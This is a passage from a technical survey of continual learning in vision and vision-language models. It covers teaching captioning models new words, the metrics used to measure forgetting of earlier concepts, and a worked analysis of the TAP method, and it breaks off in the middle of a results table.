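CLIP compares a photograph with a list of names it is given, but a captioning model has to produce the name itself. It writes a sentence about a picture one word at a time, and at each step a softmax layer gives a probability to every word in the model's dictionary. The model therefore can't write a word that the dictionary lacks.

### Training only the new words

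Mao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning like a Child*, taught a finished captioning model new words from a few captioned photographs. Their model combines an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet with a recurrent network that keeps track of the sentence so far. Each word k in the dictionary has a vector u_k of 512 numbers. The model uses this vector to read the word and also to score it as the next word:

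score_k = u_k·x + b_k

Here x summarises the image and the sentence so far, and b_k is the word's bias, its general tendency to appear. To teach the concept "cat", the researchers did the following:

1. They added 29 words, including "cat", "kitten" and "pawing", each with its own vector.
2. They fixed the vectors of all the original words and every other weight in the model, and trained only the new vectors on captioned cat photographs.
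3. They set the biases of the new words to the average bias of the old words and kept them there.

The third step is necessary because the training captions are full of new words, so training would otherwise raise the biases of those words for every image, including images without cats. Even with the biases held fixed, u_k·x would contain a constant part that acts as another bias, because the average of x is not zero. The researchers therefore subtract the average from x first.

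With the old weights fixed, an old word keeps its score for the same image and preceding words, as an old name does when CLIP's candidate list grows. Captions can still change because a new word such as "cat" may outscore "dog" on a photograph of a dog. Once the model writes "cat", the new word's vector influences the rest of the sentence.

For two of their datasets, Mao and colleagues removed every COCO photograph of a cat or a motorcycle. They trained the base model on the rest and used the removed images to teach and test the new words. They scored each new word with an f score, which combines how often the model is right when it writes the word with how often it writes the word when it should. For old concepts, they compared the model's captions of other COCO images with human captions using BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

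| Model | "Cat": f score | "Cat": BLEU-4 on old images | "Motorcycle": f score | "Motorcycle": BLEU-4 on old images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.301 |
| New words trained on new images only | 0.875 | 0.274 | 0.784 | 0.299 |
| New words trained on new and old images | 0.881 | 0.273 | 0.790 | 0.303 |
| Whole model retrained on everything | 0.866 | 0.277 | 0.797 | 0.305 |

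Training only the new words worked as well as full retraining and took less than 2% of the time, and captions of old images barely changed. Training on 10 to 50 new images gave results close to training on all 2,840 cat or 1,854 motorcycle photographs. However, ImageNet's labels include several breeds of cat, so the "cat" result mainly shows that the model learned a name.

The third dataset is a stricter test because none of its three concepts, "quidditch", "t-rex" and "samisen" (a Japanese string instrument), is among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Each has 50 photographs. The f scores were 0.854, 0.861 and 0.630 respectively. Full retraining scored 0 on quidditch and samisen and 0.213 on t-rex, because 150 photographs had little influence among the tens of thousands in COCO. A jointly trained model is therefore a poor reference when the new concepts have very few images.

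### Freezing the encoder or the decoder

In *ContCap*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested freezing either the image encoder or the text decoder of a captioning model. The decoder is the part that writes the sentence. They first trained the model on COCO images of 19 concepts, from "bicycle" to "cow". Then, without access to the old images, they taught it "person", five new concepts together, or the same five one after another. When they froze the decoder, they still let the weights for newly added words train.

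The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human captions and give more weight to informative words. Each cell shows the score on the 19 old concepts, then the score on the new ones.

| What trained | "Person" added | Five concepts added together | Five added one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9.4 / 43.6 | 9.8 / 54.2 | 4.5 / 13.2 |
| Decoder only (encoder frozen) | 14.3 / 40.4 | 15.6 / 43.4 | 7.8 / 19.2 |
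| Encoder and new words (decoder frozen) | 16.3 / 26.3 | 20.8 / 38.0 | 9.9 / 12.3 |
| Everything, with the old model's captions as extra targets | 25.3 / 32.6 | 25.1 / 38.2 | 10.0 / 15.1 |

When the encoder is frozen, any damage to the captions of old images comes from the decoder. After learning "person", the frozen-encoder model described a cat as "a person is cutting a piece of paper on a cutting board". When the decoder was frozen instead, the weights for the old words stayed the same, but the encoder's features changed.

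Nguyen and colleagues conclude that freezing the encoder works better than freezing the decoder. Their results support this only for the new concepts, since freezing the decoder gave higher scores on the old ones in all three experiments. The largest gain on old concepts after adding "person" came from a different method, in which the old model captions the new images and the updated model is trained to match those captions.

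The tables have no score for the model before it learned the new concepts, so readers can't tell how much of its original quality each method preserved. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the combination Mao and colleagues used, which freezes the encoder and the old decoder weights while training the new words. They treat freezing both parts as leaving the model unchanged.

### Training images towards fixed word vectors

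Rebillard, Hurtado and colleagues (2024), in *Continually Learn to Map Visual Concepts to Large Language Models*, fixed the language side and trained the image side. Their method, Continual Visual Mapping, is meant for devices too small to run a large pretrained image encoder:

1. A frozen language model encodes the sentence "This is an image of" followed by each concept's name. The resulting vector is the concept's anchor and never changes.
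2. A small image network learns to place each photograph closer to its own anchor than to the anchor of a wrong concept, by at least a set margin.
3. A penalty discourages changes in the distances between images and the anchors of earlier concepts. The system also stores some old images and trains on them again.
4. At test time, the answer is the closest anchor among the concepts taught so far.

After ten sessions on CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, Continual Visual Mapping reached 32.9% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for iCaRL. Its accuracy on earlier sessions had fallen by 40.1 points on average, compared with 23.2 for iCaRL, so it learned new concepts better but forgot more of what it learned. Fixed anchors prevent forgetting in the classifier, but the image network keeps changing, so its representations of old photographs drift away from their anchors.

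The anchors let the system attempt concepts it has never been taught. Rebillard and colleagues measured 7.9% accuracy on unseen concepts, compared with about 3% for guessing. The system chooses from a list of names, so these results don't show whether a model would use a word correctly in a sentence.

### New words in current language models

Current language models build text from tokens, which can be pieces of words, so they can spell words they were never trained on. Teaching a model a new word now usually means adding one token and training only that token's vector. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses this method to attach new words to concepts such as unusually short answers.

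Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, tested how learning new words affects old abilities. They taught seven text-only language models 100 made-up words from 1,000 sentences, then measured the loss, or prediction error, on ordinary encyclopedia text. Training only the new words' vectors left the loss unchanged to two decimal places in every model, while training all the weights raised it by 0.51 to 11.59. In a smaller test, they taught a model a new symbol for multiplication. Training all the weights lowered its accuracy on ordinary addition from 100% to 0%, because it began to multiply instead. Training only the new symbol's vector left addition at 100%.

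Their proof that nothing is forgotten assumes that the model never moves from an old word to a new one. A captioner has to do this whenever a picture shows the new concept. The measured forgetting of 0.00 doesn't depend on the assumption, but it comes from text alone, where no picture could prompt the wrong word.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added vectors for a new singular noun and its plural to a vision-language model. They taught it the words from 30 examples, with pictures of one creature or several. The accompanying text gave no clue to which word was plural. The model still learned some of the new words' grammar from the pictures, preferring the correct verb form in new sentences more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns.

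*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models match shapes and faces much better when the things shown have names. The models often fail on unnamed things even though their internal features contain the necessary detail. This is consistent with the earlier result from Gideoni and colleagues, whose captioning model almost never named the concepts withheld from its training, although its image encoder already represented them.

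### Inserting a concept without training

*Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines what a frozen vision-language model needs to receive before it names an object. LLaVA-1.5-7B divides an image into 576 patches and passes one feature per patch to its language model. Bhattacharjee replaced the features of the patches covering one object, such as a truck, with features for an absent concept, such as a giraffe, and checked whether the caption mentioned a giraffe. The image and the model's weights stayed the same.

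| Replacement features | Captions that name the new concept (%) |
|---|---|
| The concept's mean feature, repeated in every patch | 2.0 |
| Features copied from a real photograph of the concept | 50.0 |
| Random draws from the mean and four main directions of variation | 59.3 |

The features in the last row are sampled from a normal distribution. Its mean and directions of variation are estimated from at most twelve images of the concept and take up 20 KB. Estimating them from four images worked nearly as well, at 56.0%. Random variation of the right overall size but in no particular direction gave only 13.3%, so the model needs patches that vary as the patches of a real object do.

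A class mean can therefore be enough for a classifier but not for a language model, which takes a whole set of patch features as input. A set of identical copies of the mean doesn't resemble the patch features of an object.

Insertion also disturbed the rest of the caption. Retention, the share of the original caption's other content words that remained, was 0.376. Copying a real object's features gave almost the same figure, 0.378, so the loss comes mainly from replacing the patches. Retention does not measure forgetting, because it covers only the edited image and the weights are the same for every other image.

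The experiment used everyday objects whose names LLaVA already knew, so it doesn't show that the method can teach a word. Success also depended on the image encoder. The same four-direction description worked in only 30.0% of cases on each of two models with other encoders, though using more directions raised this to 38.7% and 46.7%.

### How far a made-up word extends

A model that has learned a word must also stop using it where it no longer applies. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 objects, each paired with a made-up word. A third of the objects were familiar (such as a chair), a third combined familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster), and a third were invented. The researchers altered each object step by step, for example by removing parts, bending its shape or changing its colour, which gave 19,176 images.

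Five vision-language models were shown an object with its made-up word, then an altered version of the object. The models had to name the altered object or rate from 1 to 7 whether the word still applied. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of the same kind. The models learned each word only from the prompt, so their weights did not change.

The models used the made-up word most often for invented objects and least often for familiar ones, which already had a name. Changes to shape affected both human and model judgements more than changes to colour did, but the models kept applying the word for longer. By the tenth step of removing parts or bending the shape, the average human rating was below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. Given pairs of completely different objects, Qwen2-VL still accepted the same word for both in 30% of cases.

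These models are older and mostly small, so stronger current ones may apply new words more selectively. The researchers also checked 100 pairs of altered images by hand and found 18 faulty. Even so, high accuracy on photographs of a new concept alone does not show that a model has learned the word, because a model that applies the word to everything would also score well.

Frozen features can limit what a word can cover. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) stored one mean per word, computed from frozen visual features. Words for categories that the encoder already separated were easiest to learn, and words for broader but coherent categories could still be learned. Accuracy fell towards chance when one word covered unrelated categories.

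### Scoring old words in sentences and in a list

How a tester asks for a word strongly affects the score. Bhattacharjee asked the same model about the same inserted concept in four ways and, in three of them, also checked for an unrelated concept absent from the image.

| Test | Names the inserted concept (%) | Names the absent concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 59.3 | not tested |
| "List every object you can see" | 64.7 | 3.3 |
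| Choice between two objects, both or neither | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| Yes-or-no question | 88.0 | 5.3 |

The results differ by 29 points although the image features came from the same edit. A multiple-choice list supplies the word, while a caption requires the model to produce it. A model can therefore stop using an old word in captions and still choose it correctly from a list. Tür and colleagues also found that using a word and accepting it are different abilities. The rank correlation between the two was 0.29 to 0.45 in four of their five models, but 0.86 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

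Scores for whole captions can hide the loss of a single word. Suppose a model uses "dog" for 80 of 100 dog photographs, and after learning "cat" it uses "dog" for 60 and "cat" for the other 20. It has lost a quarter of its correct answers, but if captions average eleven words, fewer than 2% of the words have changed, so a score that counts matching words falls by less than two points. The BLEU-4 scores of Mao and colleagues show that old captions stayed good overall, but not whether the model still used "dog" correctly. There may have been some confusion, since adding old images to the training slightly improved their f score for "cat".

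A fair test of old words scores both forms of answer on the same images:

1. Before teaching anything, caption a fixed set of images of old concepts. For each old word, record how often the model uses it correctly and how often it uses it for something else.
2. Accept synonyms and rephrasings. Bhattacharjee's automatic check missed a caption that described "a glass of wine" because the target was "wine glass".
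3. Show the same images with a list of old and new names, including "none of these". Add images that show none of the listed concepts, to catch a model that agrees with everything.
4. After each session, repeat both tests with the same prompts and settings. Report old words that resemble the new ones separately, such as "dog" after "cat".

If the model still chooses an old word correctly from the list but no longer uses it in captions, it can still connect the image with the word but has become less likely to write it. The tester should then check what it writes instead. A new word in its place suggests that the new word's score is too high, and adjusting that word's bias may fix this without retraining the old words. If accuracy on the list also falls, the tester should rerun the list without the new names. If accuracy recovers, the model was choosing the new names in place of the old word.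 If it stays low, that points to damage in the features or in the weights that connect them to the old word.

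## Measuring whether earlier concepts were forgotten

Testers measure forgetting by giving a system the same images of earlier concepts after every session and comparing the scores. But the candidate list grows between tests, so a score can drop for reasons other than forgetting. Researchers have proposed measures that handle this differently, and the same run can score very badly on one and almost perfectly on another.

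### The table of accuracies

Nearly all the measures come from one table. Its entry a(k,t) is the model's accuracy after session t on test images of the concepts from session k, when it chooses among all the names taught so far. If the run starts with known concepts, the first row is for those concepts.

The table below gives percentages for an imaginary run with four sessions of equal size. The first row is an example that *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) uses to explain its measure, and the other rows are made up.

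| Concepts from | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | After session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Session 2 | | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Session 3 | | | 84 | 74 |
| Session 4 | | | | 76 |
| All taught so far | 70 | 75 | 70 | 65 |

The final accuracy is the last entry in the bottom row, 65%. The average incremental accuracy is the mean of that row, 70%. The two measures can rank systems differently. When Wang and colleagues ran ten sessions on ImageNet-R, the method ENGINE had a higher average than HASTEN (86.23% against 85.88%) but a lower final accuracy (80.45% against 80.83%).

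If the batches differ in size, the tester also has to choose how to combine the rows. Suppose a system ends with 80% accuracy on 50 known concepts and 40% on each of five later batches of ten. Its accuracy over all the test images is 60%, but the plain mean of the six rows is 46.7%, because the 50 known concepts count no more than a batch of ten. Masana and colleagues weight the rows by the number of concepts, which gives 60%. A paper should state which version it uses.

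Neither version shows how accuracy divides between old and new concepts. Many papers combine the two in a harmonic mean:

H = 2 · A_known · A_new / (A_known + A_new)

A system that scores 80% on known concepts and 40% on new ones has a harmonic mean (H) of 53.3%, while the ordinary mean is 60%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score and is zero if either score is zero. The few-shot system described earlier, which scored 48% overall without learning any new concept, therefore has a harmonic mean of 0%.

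The harmonic mean (H) does not measure forgetting. If accuracy on the known concepts falls from 80% to 70% while accuracy on the new ones rises from 40% to 50%, H rises from 53.3% to 58.3%.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

Chaudhry and colleagues define the forgetting of a session's concepts as the highest accuracy they ever had before the last session, minus their accuracy at the end. The forgetting measure is the average over all T sessions except the last:

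F = 1/(T − 1) × the sum over k < T of [ max over t < T of a(k,t) − a(k,T) ]

In the table, the three earlier sessions lose 30, 10 and 10 points, so F is 16.7 points.

A slightly older measure, backward transfer, comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. It compares the final accuracy with the accuracy right after the system learned the concepts:

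BWT = 1/(T − 1) × the sum over k < T of [ a(k,T) − a(k,k) ]

A negative value means a loss. The changes in the same table are −20, −10 and −10 points, so backward transfer is −13.3. The two measures disagree about session 1, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 80% before it fell to 50%. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that backward transfer misses the loss of this intermediate gain. Their own measure, F, is slightly too large when a run has many sessions and few test images, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

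Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested systems whose candidate list never grew. On CIFAR-100, their network had a separate output layer for each of 20 sessions and received the session label, so it always chose among five names. In another test, every session used the same ten digits, rotated by a different angle. A plain network that trained on each image once finished with 53% accuracy and a backward transfer of −8 points. When it trained on each session's images five times, it finished with 43% and −40 points. The test had not become harder, so training on the later sessions caused the whole loss.

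Later papers applied the same formulas to class-incremental runs, where the longer list also lowers the scores, as Masana and colleagues object.

### Horse, car and zebra

A small example separates the two effects. Suppose an encoder maps each image to a single number, its feature. In session 1, the classifier learns horses and cars, storing a mean feature of 0 for "horse" and 10 for "car". Four horse test images have the features −1, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and four car test images have the features 8, 9, 10 and 11. All eight are closest to the correct mean.

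In session 2, the system learns zebras, whose mean is 2. The horse at 1.5 is now 0.5 from the zebra mean and 1.5 from the horse mean, so the system classifies it as a zebra. It still classifies the other seven images correctly. Accuracy on the old concepts has fallen from 8/8 to 7/8, so measured forgetting is 12.5 percentage points. Yet the encoder and both old means have not changed. A system that learned all three concepts at once would store the same three means and make the same mistake.

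The same thing happens on real data. Hu and colleagues report the forgetting measure for two classifiers on frozen CLIP features, class means and ACIL, neither of which loses anything by learning in sequence. The table gives their scores, in points, for equal sessions and for runs that start with half of the concepts.

| Dataset | Class means, equal sessions | Class means, half first | ACIL, equal sessions | ACIL, half first |
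|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (dishes) | 6.22 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 2.94 |
| Cars | 5.11 | 2.51 | 5.48 | 2.27 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 4.86 | 2.31 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| SUN (scenes) | 8.12 | 3.51 | 8.41 | 4.52 |

Every score is above zero only because the list of names grows. The scores also depend on how the tester divided the vocabulary. Using class means produces the same final classifier under both divisions, but the forgetting measure is about half as large when half of the concepts come first, because the first test already has many names on the list and later sessions add fewer.

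A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a classifier such as class means on the same division. DualPrompt, which trains extra inputs to the encoder, had a forgetting score of 24.28 on Food with equal sessions, 18 points more than class means. Training probably caused most of that difference, but the comparison is only approximate because a longer list of classes lowers some classifiers' accuracy more than others'.

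### Cumulative accuracy

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, proposed taking the new names off the list before scoring. Their cumulative accuracy b(k,t) works as follows:

1. Take the test images of all concepts from session 1 up to session k.
2. Score them with the system as it is after session t.
3. Ignore the scores of all names taught after session k, and pick the highest of the rest.
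4. Count the share of correct answers.

Cumulative forgetting is the highest value of b(k,t) so far minus its current value, averaged over the earlier sessions. In the example, the tester ignores "zebra" and asks only whether each old image looks more like a horse or a car. All eight answers are right before and after session 2, so cumulative forgetting is zero.

The list still contains every name the system had learned by session k. With ten concepts per session and k = 3, the list has 30 names, so confusing a concept from session 1 with one from session 3 counts as an error. Giving the system the session label would hide that mistake.

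The researchers compared the two measures on CIFAR-100 in ten sessions. The table shows forgetting in points.

| Stored images per concept | Classic measure | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning, and that the classic measure of forgetting doesn't apply there. Their networks started from random weights and were not frozen. They trained the networks on each new session together with the stored images, then rebalanced the output layer using the stored images alone. The figures therefore show how much the two measures can differ, but do not predict the scores of a frozen encoder without stored images.

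For class means on a frozen encoder, cumulative forgetting is exactly zero by construction, because the features, means and names all stay the same. Any other result points to a bug. The same is true of fixed text features. With ridge regression or a shared covariance, new images slightly change the scores of old names, so cumulative accuracy can rise or fall even when these methods match joint training exactly.

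The row with two stored images shows a weakness of the cumulative measure. Almost the entire 81.6-point loss disappears when the new names are removed from the list, but the length of the list can't account for all of the loss. The same procedure with every old image stored reached 66.8% on all 100 names, so a list of that length need not lower accuracy by more than about 33 points. Much of the rest is probably due to a bias towards the newest names. This bias will affect users, because the new names stay on the list when they use the system.

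The horse example shows this more clearly with a softmax layer than with class means. Suppose the layer trains only on zebra photographs until it labels every image a zebra, as explained in the section on classifiers. The zebra score may be too high for every image, while the horse and car scores are intact. Training may also have damaged the horse score, moving the boundary between "horse" and "car" from 5 to 0.25. The horses at 0.5 and 1.5 are then classified as cars even when "zebra" is not on the list.

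| Classifier after session 2 | Old images right, three names | Old images right, "horse" and "car" only | Classic forgetting | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Softmax layer, zebra score too high | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Softmax layer, horse score also damaged | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 100 | 25 |

Cumulative forgetting gives the first two classifiers the same perfect score, although class means make a single unavoidable mistake and the other classifier is useless for old concepts. The classic measure distinguishes them but also counts the unavoidable mistake as forgetting. Reporting both measures is better than reporting either alone, and a comparison with a jointly trained classifier is better still. If joint training gets seven of the eight images right, class means match it and both softmax layers are 87.5 points behind.

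### Low forgetting with little learning

Because a system can't forget what it never learned, the few-shot method ADBS would have a forgetting measure of zero, the best possible score, if it really learned no new concept in the re-run by Khan and colleagues.

For this reason, Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, their term for the inability to learn new concepts. It is the accuracy of a jointly trained model on session k's concepts minus a(k,k), the system's accuracy on them just after that session. Lower is better, and a negative value means that the system did better on the new concepts than joint training. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 after ten sessions without a session label. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points. The methods that store images keep 25 per concept.

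| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10.2 | 36 | −6 |
| Plain training, stored images | 12.9 | 64 | −30 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 23.1 | 3 | 17 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, stored images | 33.6 | 27 | −5 |

Elastic weight consolidation forgets only three points, by far the least in the table, but ends with 23.1% accuracy. Storing some images raises its forgetting to 27 points and its accuracy to 33.6%, so ranking the two versions by forgetting would favor the less accurate one. On handwritten digits, the version without stored images forgot eight points but finished 77 points behind joint training on the last pair of digits, so it had hardly learned them.

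Intransigence alone is just as misleading, because a system that favours the newest names does very well on the newest concepts. For example, the softmax layer that calls everything a zebra gets every zebra right. Plain training with stored images has the best intransigence score, 30 points better than joint training, but its average accuracy is 12.9%.

Recent results with pretrained encoders follow the same pattern. On Cars, with ten concepts per session, Hu and colleagues measured forgetting of 7.35 for DualPrompt and 28.27 for RAPF, a method that adapts CLIP's features during the run. RAPF forgot nearly four times as much, but its average incremental accuracy was 82.12%, compared with 63.43% for DualPrompt, because it had learned far more. Class means did better than either method on both measures, with 5.11 points of forgetting and 92.11% accuracy.

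Forgetting scores are therefore safest to compare between systems that started from similar accuracy. A tester can show whether they did by printing the diagonal of the table, a(k,k), next to the last column. These measures don't cover concepts that weren't taught during the run, so a CLIP-based system also needs the zero-shot tests described earlier.

### Dividing a drop into three parts

The measures above describe how much accuracy fell. To learn why, the tester needs reference classifiers that share some of the system's handicaps but not others. With a frozen encoder, two are enough:

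- **A joint classifier on the frozen features.** It has the same settings as the system's own classifier and covers all the concepts taught so far.
- **A jointly fine-tuned encoder.** The tester trains a copy of the whole network on all the concepts at once.

This example covers only the test images of the known concepts in a run with 50 known and 50 new concepts. The accuracies below are invented.

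| Classifier | Names on the list | Accuracy on known concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System before the first new session | 50 | 88 |
| Joint classifier on frozen features | 100 | 80 |
| System after the last session | 100 | 71 |
| Jointly fine-tuned encoder | 100 | 86 |

The system has lost 17 points. Before the first new session, it had trained on only one batch, so it was a joint classifier for 50 names. The joint classifier for 100 names scores eight points lower because its list is longer. The system ends nine points below that classifier, although both use the same features and the same list, so those nine points are due to sequential training.

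The fine-tuned encoder scores six points more than the joint classifier on the frozen features, and this gap is the loss from **weak features**. It should not be added to the 17 points, because it overlaps with the loss from the longer list. In the horse example, an encoder fine-tuned on all three concepts might learn to detect stripes and move the horse at 1.5 away from the zebras. That would remove the mistake, so the same 12.5 points count toward both losses.

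For concepts from a later session k, the system and the joint classifier may differ from the start. A softmax layer that favours new names scores above the joint classifier right after session k and loses that advantage later. The full sum for any session is

a(k,k) − a(k,T) = [a(k,k) − J(k,k)] + [J(k,k) − J(k,T)] + [J(k,T) − a(k,T)]

where J(k,t) is the accuracy on session k's concepts of a joint classifier fitted on sessions 1 to t. The first bracket is the head start, the second is the cost of the longer list and the third is the cost of sequential training. A large head start means that part of the later drop was accuracy that the system owed to its bias.

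**Sequential training.** Training on classes in sequence does not change the class means already stored, but output layers trained by gradient descent can lose nearly everything they learned earlier. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) trained language models to recognize 150 kinds of user request over 15 sessions. Accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10%. They then froze the model as it stood after each session and fitted a new linear layer on the data from all 15 sessions. This layer's accuracy barely fell from the second session on, so the information was still in the features, but the model's own output layer could no longer use it. Their models processed text and kept training throughout, but the same test works for images.

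Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found something similar in a network that labels every pixel. It learned 15 kinds of object and then five more. With elastic weight consolidation, its final score (mIoU) on the old concepts was 28.1, against 55.7 for joint training. To locate the damage, they fed intermediate features from the final network into the remaining layers of the network saved before the second session. Even with features from the deeper encoder layers, this kept about 90% of the original score, compared with about 30% after plain fine-tuning. Most of the damage under elastic weight consolidation was therefore in the layers that turn features into names. They trained these networks from random weights, and a pretrained encoder might lose even less.

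**Weak features.** The size of this gap depends on the combination of encoder and dataset. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* compares an ensemble of shared-covariance classifiers on expanded frozen features with joint fine-tuning of the same encoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder and dataset | Frozen features | Joint fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
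| DINOv2-base, CIFAR-100 | 88.81 | 90.30 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2-base, TinyImageNet | 83.18 | 86.43 | 3.25 |
| DINOv2-base, Cars | 87.45 | 87.47 | 0.02 |
| DINOv2-small, Cars | 81.94 | 81.88 | −0.06 |

*Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* attributes the remaining gaps on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet to image encoders having less robust features than language models. There is no gap on Cars, but McDonnell and colleagues found one of about 21 points on that dataset with a different pretrained encoder. The negative value in the last row also shows that a fine-tuned encoder is a reference rather than an upper limit, since it can overfit or the tester may have trained it badly.

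A classifier that misses information in the features makes this gap look larger than it is, as a class-mean classifier did on Cars in McDonnell and colleagues' experiments. To estimate how much weak features reduce performance, the tester should therefore use the best classifier available for frozen features, even if the system uses a simpler one.

Joint training can be a poor reference for few-shot runs, because the joint classifier favours the known concepts, which have far more images. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* that recent few-shot methods already beat ordinary joint training. After the last session on CIFAR-100, their jointly trained network had an average accuracy of 48.1% and a generalised accuracy, which reflects known and new concepts more evenly, of 31.8%. Three standard corrections for unequal class sizes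 raised these to 55.8% and 46.8%. Without such corrections, the measured accuracy lost to sequential training can come out negative. A tester should apply the same correction to the joint classifier as to the system.

They also found that five of the eight few-shot methods they examined had used test images to choose which checkpoint to keep from the first training session. This probably makes the first accuracy in the table too high and the later drop look larger than it was.

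Prompts and adapters can change the features of an otherwise frozen encoder, which may cause forgetting that the three parts do not cover. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures this with two linear classifiers fitted on the training images of the same old concepts, one using the features from before a later session and the other using the features from after it. The difference in their test accuracy is the representation forgetting, which is zero for a completely frozen encoder. For any other system, the tester should measure it first and fit the joint classifier on the final features.

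### Individual concepts and images

An average over concepts may not show that one concept was completely forgotten. In the horse example, forgetting averages 12.5 points, but it is 25 points for horses and zero for cars. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studies this unevenness in systems that train on stored images. It derives three quantities for each old class from the gradients in the output layer. When measured during a session, these quantities reliably predict which old classes the system will have forgotten most by the end of the session. Whether they work as well for a frozen encoder without stored images is an open question.

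Models usually mistake a forgotten concept for the most similar new one. In Kalb and Beyerer's segmentation experiments, after the network learned "sheep" and "train" in the second session, it labelled horses and cows as sheep, and buses, cars and boats as trains. It labelled old concepts that didn't resemble any new one as background.

The easiest way to keep this detail is to save the system's score for every name on every test image after each session. For CIFAR-100, that is at most 10,000 images times 100 names, or 4 MB per session. The tester can then compute every accuracy and forgetting measure in this section without rerunning the system, as long as similar files exist for the reference classifiers.

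The tester can also use the files to compare results image by image, which helps when a concept has few test images. Suppose accuracy on otters falls from 80% to 72% on 100 test images, with 12 images going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If every change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. This eight-point loss is therefore weak evidence of forgetting by itself, and the tester should look for the same pattern in similar concepts.

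With class means or fixed text features, adding concepts can change a prediction only from an old concept to a new one. An image of an old concept therefore cannot go from wrong to right, and if it goes from right to wrong, the new prediction must be a new concept. If the prediction for an otter photograph changes from "otter" to "seal" and both are old concepts, something other than the list has changed, such as the features, the stored means or the image preprocessing. Ridge regression and shared covariances are again exceptions, so for these the tester should check whether the joint classifier makes the same change.

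## Working through one published result

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that their method, TAP, beat eight other methods on nine image datasets with both of CLIP's encoders frozen. They tested each dataset with its concepts split into ten equal sessions, and again with half the concepts first and the rest split over five sessions. TAP had the highest average and final accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset and split. The method is simple enough to examine part by part, and other papers have used the same benchmark, so a reader can check much of the claim without running any experiments.

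### How TAP names an image

TAP makes one prediction from photographs and one from names, then combines them.

For the photographs, it stores each concept's image count, mean feature μ_c and scatter matrix. The scatter gives the concept's own covariance Σ_c, and pooling the scatter of all taught concepts gives a shared covariance. TAP blends the two:

Σ_mix = (1 − α)Σ_shared + αΣ_c + λI

The blend keeps some of each concept's own shape and uses the pooled estimate to steady the rest. The small term λI guarantees an inverse. The shared matrix changes in every session, so TAP recomputes the blend for old concepts too, which needs no old images. The score of a concept for an image with feature φ is

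score_c = −½(φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_mix⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) − ½ log|Σ_mix|

The first term is a Mahalanobis distance. The second corrects for scatter, because a widely scattered concept is close to almost everything by this distance. Suppose features are single numbers, "otter" has mean 0 and variance 1, and "chair" has mean 4 and variance 9. An image at 1.5 has a squared distance of 2.25 from otter and only 0.69 from chair, so the image is closer to chair. With the correction, otter scores higher, at −1.13 against −1.45 for chair.

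Jerome Friedman proposed this blend in 1989. Khawand, Hanappe and Colliaux (2023) applied it to frozen features on ImageNet in *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, under the name SRDA. They found that α = 0.55 worked best on validation data.

TAP inserts each concept's name into a fixed set of sentence templates and encodes the resulting sentences. It then learns one weight per template for each new concept from the current session's images, and uses the weighted average of the encodings as the concept's text feature. A penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few templates. TAP trains only these weights by gradient descent, and it never changes them for old concepts.

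A softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities over the names taught so far, p_v from the photographs and p_s from the names. TAP multiplies them:

q(c) ∝ p_v(c)^(1−γ) · p_s(c)^γ

With γ = 0.5, the prediction from the photographs and the prediction from the names count equally. If the photographs give otter 50%, beaver 45% and badger 5%, and the names give 5%, 45% and 50%, the product gives beaver 59% and the other two about 21% each, even though neither prediction ranked beaver first. On ImageNet-R, the combination correctly named 30 test images that both predictions had got wrong on their own.

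### The main table

The table gives final accuracy in per cent after ten equal sessions. The fourth column shows the best result among the remaining six methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Names alone (zero-shot CLIP) | Class means | Best other method | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 18.48 | 47.94 | 60.76 | 64.63 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 26.43 | 40.13 | 47.16 | 49.16 |
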